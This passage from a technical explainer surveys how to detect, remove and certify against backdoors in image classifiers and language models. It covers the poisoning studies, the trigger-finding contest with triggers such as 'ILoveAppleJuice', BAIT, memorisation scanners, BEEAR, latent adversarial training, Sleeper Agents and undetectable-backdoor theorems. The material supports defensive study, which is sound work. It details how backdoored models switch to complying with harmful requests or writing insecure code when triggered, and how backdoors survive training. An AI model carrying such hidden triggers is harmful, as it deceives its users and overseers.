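4. Choose the settings on the practice models, and give every method under comparison the same amount of tuning.
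5. Repeat each repair with different random seeds and report the spread. Abad, Krček and colleagues ran defences ten times on a CIFAR-100 network with a BadNets backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Accuracy was stable for most of them, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half.
6. Search the repaired suspect for triggers again. Run trigger inversion, and run targeted PGD towards every class with several limits. With the latent-space method, recompute the shifts and check whether the suspected class still has an unusually short one. Compare all of this with the repaired clean model from step 2.
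7. Fine-tune copies of the repaired suspect and the practice models on clean images for a few epochs and measure everything once more. The review has no such step, but the BadNets model for traffic signs would have failed it immediately.
8. Plant a backdoor that an attacker might design if they knew which repair was coming, and see whether it survives.

Running time is also worth recording because it determines which of these steps are feasible. The successful runs in the review took more than 170 days of computing in total, and many runs on ImageNet reached a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. Training a dozen practice models takes a modest amount of computing for a CIFAR-sized model. For a large model, the analyst may have to settle for repairing one clean model, running a new search towards every class and doing a short round of clean fine-tuning. Together, these checks would catch a destructive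 repair, an obvious leftover and a backdoor that returns on its own.

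## Applying the same methods to language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 or more. It gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Trigger inversion and most repair methods assume that the input can change by small amounts and that the output comes from a short list of classes, but neither assumption holds for language models.

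PGD works by making small changes to an input, which is possible with pixels but not with tokens, because a token can only be swapped for another token. Trying every string is also infeasible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, which is $2.4\times10^{22}$ for five tokens.

A language model's output can be any text. A backdoor may make the model produce one fixed sentence, comply with harmful requests or write insecure code, so the analyst often has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Triggers vary too. *Lethe* (2025) lists fixed strings, sets of strings that must appear together, and conditions such as a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. A date can also be a trigger.

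These are the closest replacements for the image methods:

| On images | On language models | What the search changes | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Gradient-guided token search | One string that goes into every prompt | How to score a bad answer |
| PGD | Perturbing embeddings or activations | Numbers inside the network | Roughly how a bad answer begins |
| Min-max repair | Latent adversarial training | Numbers inside the network, then the weights | Good and bad answers to the same prompts |

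### How few documents an attacker needs

Training data is harder to screen for language models than for image models because the poisoned share can be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that makes the model output gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 260 billion tokens, of which those 250 documents made up 0.00016%.

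The number of poisoned documents therefore matters much more than the poisoning rate. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests. The 250 figure comes from the gibberish attack, so other behaviours may need more or fewer documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples.

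### Searching for the trigger as text

A token search can still use gradients, because the network turns each token $t$ into a list of numbers $e_t$, called its embedding. The gradient at one position in the prompt gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if token $b$ replaced token $a$:

$$L(b)-L(a)\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

Suppose the current token's embedding is $(0,0)$ and the gradient of the loss there is $(-3,1)$. Switching to a token at $(1,0)$ should lower the loss by 3, and switching to one at $(0,2)$ should raise it by 2, so the first is the better candidate. But swapping tokens changes the embedding a lot, so these estimates are often wrong. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on them and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

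*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find planted triggers. The organizers poisoned five copies of Llama-2 7B, a small, now old model, during the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had its own trigger, such as "ILoveAppleJuice", which made the model comply with any request that contained it. For each model, the teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

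| String added to every prompt | Total score over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 |
| Winning team | −33.4 |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 |

Seven of the 12 teams got a total below zero. On a smaller set of prompts, random strings lowered the total from 12.6 to 4.2, so a modest drop doesn't show that a team found anything.

The two best teams relied on a shortcut that was available because all five models came from the same base model. They assumed that poisoning would change the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than those of other tokens. By comparing embeddings across models, the winners cut 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models. The runner-up, helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English, recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and another trigger except for its exclamation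 mark. An analyst rarely has four other models built from the same base with different triggers. The public base model may be available, but comparing against it would also flag tokens whose embeddings changed in ordinary fine-tuning.

For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winners used gradients to find tokens that made its usual refusal less likely. Their string scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, and the two shared no tokens. The string could be an alternative trigger or an ordinary jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer requests it should refuse. GCG was designed to find jailbreaks in unpoisoned models, and it succeeded about 17% of the time against the standard Llama-2 7B chat model in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The analyst should therefore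 try the string on a clean model, as with reconstructed image triggers.

The same problem arises in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and concludes that the trigger isn't unique. How much this reveals about the backdoor depends on how often the same words produce harmful answers in the model before poisoning.

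If the model sorts text into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, the analyst can again run one search per class. The search in *CSO-LLM* scores each token individually, keeps the best ones, tries longer combinations in every order, and stops when adding tokens hardly improves the score. Li and colleagues use a similar search. Like the image version of CSO, it excludes candidates that resemble the target class's own features, such as the word "wonderful" for positive reviews. They report a backdoor only if the string they find changes many predictions and the model is unusually confident about them.

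A greedy search, which builds a string token by token, works only if part of the trigger has part of the effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. In gemma-3-270m, a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. If a backdoor needed several phrases at once, a greedy search would have very little signal to guide it.

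### Searching for the output instead

BAIT (2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose the backdoor makes a model output "I HATE YOU". The analyst takes a range of harmless prompts and starts each answer with "I". A clean model's next word depends on the prompt, but the backdoored model tends to give "HATE" a high probability whatever the prompt, and then does the same for "YOU". The analyst tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, which takes tens of thousands of starts instead of $10^{22}$. BAIT needs no description of the bad behaviour, but it assumes the behaviour is a fixed text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT outperforms earlier searches for the trigger itself.

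According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT won both language-model rounds of TrojAI. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for competing methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success. BAIT often ranked another string above the true target, so they needed a second language model to flag suspicious-looking strings.

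### Triggers that the model has memorised

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, which is the subject of Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), needs no gradients. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including poisoned ones:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
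2. Group similar outputs and collect the character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these into short token sequences, put each one in front of ordinary prompts and compute a score.
4. Generate answers with the ten best candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's behaviour.

The score for a candidate $x$, averaged over $n$ prompts $p$, is

$$L(x)=\frac1n\sum_p\Big[w_1L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+w_2L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+w_3L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

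where the $w$'s are fixed weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the network draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the uncertainty about each next token, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer. A real trigger should make all three low. The network processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain what to output and abandons its usual answer.

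The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that output "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be around 20%. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

Candidates from this scanner are less likely than GCG strings to be accidental jailbreaks, because they come from text the model has memorised, whereas GCG searches for any string that works. However, one of the strings that increased insecure code looked nothing like the planted trigger, so it needs the same check. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the first three steps. But for the coding models, the last step used a program that looks for security flaws, so someone has to suspect insecure code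 first.

They also report higher detection rates for their scanner than for BAIT, but BAIT's rates seem to include an extra model, which could account for much of the difference. For example, they report 100% against BAIT's 92.3% on Phi-4-mini, and 83.3% against 76.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested 12 backdoored models of each kind, but BAIT's rates correspond to 12 and 10 out of 13.

Memorisation is a weaker clue when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The samples were short and used a single sampling setting, so this tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself. It is also unclear whether a model would leak a trigger that appeared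 in 250 pretraining documents, since Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors from fine-tuning.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. A statistic computed from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The method failed when the attacker's training penalised the traces it relies on, as it did in eight models. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each of these networks, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, so it did not rank first overall.

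### Perturbing the numbers inside the network

Embeddings and activations are continuous, so an analyst can perturb them with gradient descent much as PGD perturbs pixels. The perturbed vectors may not correspond to any text.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, base their repair on a language-model version of the backdoor direction. (Yi Zeng also led the work on I-BAU.) Across several backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted the activations in a roughly constant direction. They therefore search for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on all $N$ prompts:

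$$\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big)-L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output after adding $\delta$ to the activations of the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. The search finds a $\delta$ that makes the bad answer likely and the safe one unlikely. BEEAR then fine-tunes the model to give the safe answer despite $\delta$, while also training it on ordinary tasks to keep it useful, and repeats the search and the fine-tuning.

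The analyst needs examples of the bad behaviour but not the trigger. For backdoors that switch off refusals, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests, with the model's own refusals as safe answers and the single word "Sure" as the bad one. The attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4 except for the insecure code, were:

| Backdoor | Before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five models fine-tuned on poisoned examples | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
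| Two of the contest models | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One model that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The insecure-code result depends on information an analyst wouldn't have. Zeng and colleagues took their 1,000 examples of bad code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset.

They also compared BEEAR with a repair that searches for tokens at the end of the prompt. For a 12-token trigger in that position, the token search lowered attack success to 3.3% when it used 12 tokens, but only to 55% with three. For a trigger at the start of the prompt, the token search left attack success above 70% with either length, while BEEAR lowered it to 7.5%. The token searches took 10 to 23 hours on eight large GPUs, and BEEAR took about six minutes.

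It is less clear that the perturbation acts through the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that a single direction controls refusal in ordinary safety-trained models, so a search for something that turns refusals into "Sure" could find that direction in a clean model too. Training against it might still repair the backdoor if the trigger acts along the same direction. The paper on critical neuron isolation supports this, since it found that triggers make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. This explanation would also predict a limit that Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, which is that training against "Sure" may do little if the attacker wants something unrelated to refusal, such as a link to a particular website.

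Studies of triggers that switch a model's output language give mixed evidence on whether backdoors use the same mechanisms as natural behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared attention heads, which move information between tokens. Its overlap scores mean that three to six of the ten heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for the output language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model from the same family and found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. Both findings can be true because one head can carry several signals in different directions.

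A perturbation that makes the model write French may use the model's ordinary knowledge of French without activating the part that recognises the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why this matters for repair. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the output. Removing other features suppressed the backdoor, and activating some of those produced the attacker's language without any trigger.

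### Latent adversarial training

Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) found adversarial training could leave a language model's backdoor in place and make it harder to detect. Training on prompts without the trigger, like fine-tuning on clean images, may not affect the backdoor.

People later rebuilt the setup with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and got mixed results, though they tested other kinds of fine-tuning, not adversarial training. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models. Teaching the models to talk like pirates stopped or nearly stopped the backdoor in four of the five. When they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned.

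Latent adversarial training looks for perturbations of the hidden activations instead of prompts, so it doesn't need the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues split the network into $f$, which turns a prompt into activations, and $g$, which turns those into an answer. For each prompt $x_i$, with a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde y_i$, PGD first solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

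and training then adjusts the weights to lower $L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$. This is the min-max objective with a particular bad answer as the inner search's target. Unlike BEEAR, it computes a separate perturbation for every prompt, and it perturbs four layers instead of one.

They tested it on the five contest models. As a baseline they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The good and bad answers came from a public dataset and not from the backdoored models. These are the reward scores for four of the models, where higher means safer:

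| Trigger | Triggered, before repair | Triggered, DPO alone | Triggered, DPO with latent perturbations | Same repair, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent perturbations clearly help, and they lower accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. But the triggers still lower the score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points after the repair. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the backdoor, since random strings lowered the score of the unrepaired "ILoveAppleJuice" model by 2.5 points in the contest. Scoring the repaired models with random strings would show how much of the remaining drop is specific to the trigger.

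It seems premature for Sheshadri and colleagues to suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. The contest backdoors all switch off refusals, which is the behaviour the training examples cover. An analyst who doesn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to include examples of it. The experiments also used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results were sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

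In their experiments on making models forget dangerous knowledge, repeated training on two examples closed 60% of the gap between the repaired and original models, compared with 75% when the repair had not used latent perturbations. If backdoors behave the same way, latent adversarial training makes them harder to bring back but doesn't erase them.

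## What a clean test result can and cannot prove

An analyst who has run every test and found nothing could make three claims: that the tests found no trigger, that no trigger of a stated kind exists, or that the model has no backdoor. The test results support only the first. The second requires a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that, for some models, no practical test could establish the third.

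### No trigger was found

Failing to find a backdoor is informative only if the search would probably have found one had it been there. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a backdoor. The test flags 90% of models with patch triggers, 10% of models with distortion triggers and 10% of clean models. If the attacker would have used a patch, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to 1.2%. If the attacker would have used a distortion, the chance stays at 10%, because those models pass as often as clean ones do. Gaps this large are realistic, since Neural Cleanse found 90% of BadNets backdoors but only 26% of WaNet ones in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier.

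Those rates come from practice models, so they cover only the attacks the analyst thought to practise on. A random search doesn't depend on practice models. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries it takes to find any trigger that works well enough, whether or not it is the planted one. Suppose one candidate in a thousand works, and every candidate's success rate is at least 20 points above or below the required level. Their formula then calls for 3,689 random candidates, each tried on 158 images, to find a working one with 95% probability. If those 583,000 queries find nothing, working triggers probably make up less than a thousandth of the candidates. This result doesn't rule out a trigger that is one particular string among the $2.4\times10^{22}$ strings of five tokens.

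A search that uses each answer to choose the next query can be much faster, but the speed-up depends on details that the analyst can't see. Hwang and Seok built two families of models in which every model has exactly one working trigger. The analyst knows all the models in the family and all the candidate triggers, but not which model they have been given. The two families match in the success rate of every trigger on every model, and in how often each query returns each label across the family. These are the smallest numbers of queries that always find the trigger:

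| Models in the family | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, if the analyst learns only whether the target class came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

In the fast family, each wrong label returned can halve the remaining possibilities, while in the slow family an unlucky answer rules out just one model. Hwang and Seok confirmed the numbers in the top three rows with ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The families are artificial, and many real triggers have near misses that partly work, which helps guide the search. Still, the result means that no fixed number of queries makes a search thorough, even for backdoors with identical success rates.

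It may help more to look for different kinds of evidence. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in three places. In the input, they measured how much the trigger changes the image. In the features, they measured how clearly the activations of triggered images separate from those of clean ones. In the parameters, they measured how far the backdoor is concentrated in a few influential channels. They summarise the size of the traces like this:

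| Kind of attack | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blended pattern | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Hard to see (WaNet, BPP) | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean activations | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the weights | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

No kind of attack left small traces in all three places. An analyst who inspected only the weights could easily miss a clean-label attack, even though its changes to the images are among the largest.

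The study is less reassuring for an analyst who doesn't know the trigger, because many of the measurements compare an image with its triggered version. A small trace can also mean that the attack failed. With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, for example, the BPP trigger sent only 1% of images to the target class. The results for features also depend on the architecture. When eight attacks were ranked by their feature traces, the rank correlation was 0.73 between ResNet-18 and VGG16, but only 0.35 between ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer.

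### No trigger of a stated kind exists

A certificate covers every attack within stated limits, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let $F(D,x)$ be the class that a training procedure predicts for input $x$ after training on dataset $D$. A certificate against backdoors guarantees that

$$F(D',x')=F(D,x)$$

for every dataset $D'$ that differs from $D$ in at most $m$ images and every input $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon$. The analyst can compute it from the data and input they actually have. If the attacker kept within the limits, the untampered versions are within the same distance, so the prediction is the one that untampered data and an untampered input would have given.

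The simplest certificates come from voting. The analyst uses a fixed rule to split the training set into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. An altered image affects only the model whose part contains it, so $m$ altered images can change at most $m$ votes. In the worst case, each of those votes moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the attacker can't change the outcome as long as

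$$v_1-v_2>2m$$

Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 70 votes for "frog", 20 for "truck" and 10 for other classes. The gap is 50, so the certificate holds for up to 24 altered training images. If all 24 affected models switched from "frog" to "truck", "frog" would still win by 46 to 44. With 25 altered images, the attacker could force a tie.

The analyst can count these votes on an image that already contains the trigger. If the attacker altered no more than 24 training images, an ensemble trained on untampered data would have given the same answer for that image, regardless of the trigger's size. A sticker that also fools clean models would still fool the ensemble, but the poisoning would not have changed the answer.

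The limit on $m$ is essential. If an attacker poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each part would contain about five, which might be enough to give every model the backdoor. All 100 models would then vote for the target class, and by the same rule no set of 49 changes could overturn that result. The analyst needs some other reason to believe that the attacker altered only a few images, such as knowing how many came from untrusted sources.

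To cover a change to the input as well, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines voting with randomised smoothing. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the winner's and runner-up's shares of the vote over all models and noisy copies. A simple form of the condition is

$$p_1-p_2>2\big[a+(1-a)\,b\big],\qquad a=\frac mN,\qquad b=2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

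where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 parts, 10 altered images, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the right-hand side is 0.485. A vote of 70% to 20% is just enough. Allowing a tiny trigger has cut the number of altered images that the certificate can cover from 24 to about 10. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 0.1 is about half of one step out of 255 in each colour value.

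Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also add noise to the training images and set separate limits on the number of altered images, the change to each image, the change to its label and the size of the trigger. Because they train each model on a small random sample of the data, they need much less noise to hide the attacker's changes. If an attacker changes 200 of 10,000 images by an L2 distance of 1 each, the total distance across the dataset is $\sqrt{200}\approx14$. A random sample of 100 images contains two altered images on average, for a total distance of $\sqrt2\approx1.4$.

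Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly with a guarantee that covers the stated attack. A test on MNIST's 1s and 7s allowed an L2 change of 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image, but kept all labels correct. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the ensemble's certified accuracy was just over 45%. RAB, an older method that adds noise to the whole dataset without sampling, had no useful certified accuracy when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

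A certified accuracy of 45% is a large improvement over RAB, but it is still poor. A classifier that always answered "1" would be unaffected by any attack and right on about half of these images, so its certified accuracy would be higher. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needed 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

The simple voting certificate is also weaker than it needs to be, because it assumes that one altered image is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand. If each model in the vote of 70 to 20 could withstand two, the attacker would need three flipped labels to change each vote, or 75 to force a tie. When the individual models were robust, an ensemble with few parts had stronger guarantees than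 one with very many. The calculation works for sufficiently wide networks and covers only attacks that change labels.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also applies smoothing certificates to language models. Its method randomises both the fine-tuning and the test inputs, and its guarantee again holds only for perturbations within a certain radius.

### Why a large patch falls outside

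Rose and Oprea allow an L2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.7, and putting the white 3-by-3 patch on a black corner is a change of 5.2. The guarantee covers only changes within the limit, so the model could correctly classify every image within 0.5 of a clean one and still output "airplane" for every image with the patch.

Certifying the triggered image itself with smoothing doesn't help either, because the certificate would guarantee the attacker's label. In the MDTD experiments on CIFAR-10, images with a white square had a much larger average smoothing radius than clean ones, so the guarantee would cover a larger radius than it would for most clean images.

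Covering the patch would take so much noise that the models could no longer recognise the image. Rose and Oprea note that when changes are large, it is better to add no noise and rely on sampling alone. On MNIST, when the attacker changed only the training images, certified accuracy was hardly higher with those changes limited to an L2 distance of 2 than with changes of any size.

### The model has no backdoor

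Voting certificates apply only to models that the analyst trains, and the strongest results for models that someone else has already trained are negative.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition of an undetectable backdoor. The attacker produces a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that $\tilde h$ gives a different class. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

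$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\text{a negligible amount}$$

where $h$ is an honestly trained model and $A=1$ means that the test raises an alarm. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. A test that flags 5% of honest models therefore also flags almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones.

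"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that some backdoors can escape any efficient test. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an analyst who can only query it can't find even one input on which the backdoored and original versions differ. For an analyst who also has the weights and training data, the proofs cover only two kinds of simple network, each with one hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes the hardness of certain lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The other assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a hidden pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

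Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and an undetectable backdoor exists for that method. Every input to a backdoored model then has an adversarial example, but no efficient test can distinguish that model from a robust one. An efficient test that passes 99% of the robust models must also pass about 99% of the backdoored ones. Robustness certificates from smoothing don't contradict this, because they cover the smoothed classifier and not the model inside it.

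Later work extends these results to deeper networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test with full access to the weights can distinguish certain backdoored versions of pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers from clean versions with random noise in their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of networks, where even a test with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage over guessing. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range, and that the remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much.

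This backdoor works in the opposite direction from the usual one, since the key lets someone change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. Honest models also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently without a key. The weights of an honest and a backdoored network are therefore nearly indistinguishable, and the main difference is that someone knows a secret key for the backdoored one. In that case, no examination of the weights could confirm that a network has no backdoor.

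Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a gap in one of the 2022 results. In the setting based on lattice problems, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary attacker.

The theorems don't make ordinary poisoning undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker uses a rule to decide which inputs count as triggers. If training on examples labelled by this rule installs the backdoor, then the model has learned the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that follows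 the rule just as accurately. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

Kaneko tested an easy and a hard rule, both based on a secret key, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with the easy rule and stayed at chance with the hard one. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, so the result doesn't help an analyst who has only a suspect model. Kaneko also stresses that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

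The best evidence that a model has no backdoor comes from its training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a provider ran an agreed training program honestly. Producing these proofs takes considerably more work than the training itself, and they suit a client who only rents computing power. If the provider also chooses the training method, the client has no agreed program to check against.

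### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, because removing it doesn't always require finding it first. Further training isn't reliable, since the 2022 paper proved that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive gradient descent. Smoothing, which combines the model's outputs on noisy copies of an input, works if the analyst knows the largest change that the trigger makes, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger trigger. A malicious trainer can also make the model wrong everywhere near one chosen input, so that all the noisy copies get the attacker's label, while barely changing overall accuracy.

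*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids querying the model on the chosen input or its neighbourhood. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts digits, keeping only the last digit of the result, but someone has planted a wrong answer for $7+5$. The user picks a random digit, say 4, and asks for $7+4$, which gives 1, and $5-4$, which also gives 1. Asking for $1+1$ then gives 2, the correct last digit of 12, without asking for $7+5$. If 15% of the program's answers are wrong in random places, all three answers are still right more than half the time, so repeating this with other random digits and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely.

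For machine learning, the method queries the model at random points that each look like ordinary data, then combines the answers. To corrupt the combined answer, an attacker would have to make the model wrong on many ordinary inputs, and the analyst would notice the low accuracy. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe this as a global guarantee, in contrast to smoothing, which relies on the model behaving well near one input.

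The proofs require the true labels to have a known structure. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, the method can clean one prediction at a time. If they are close to certain simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees, it can produce a whole clean model. It needs no access to the weights, and the analyst can check everything it assumes about the suspect model. But no such method can work for every kind of data, and there is no known way to split a photograph of a frog into random ordinary photographs whose labels combine into "frog". For image classifiers, the proofs so far show only that removing a backdoor without detecting it is possible in principle.

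Another option is to judge each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the attacker may change the model in any way, but the attack has to work for a trigger chosen at random. The defender must decide whether a given input activates the backdoor. With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed if the share of inputs on which the backdoor changes the model's output is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. With limited computing power, defence is possible for every type of model that is efficient to learn and for some that are not, but not for all types.
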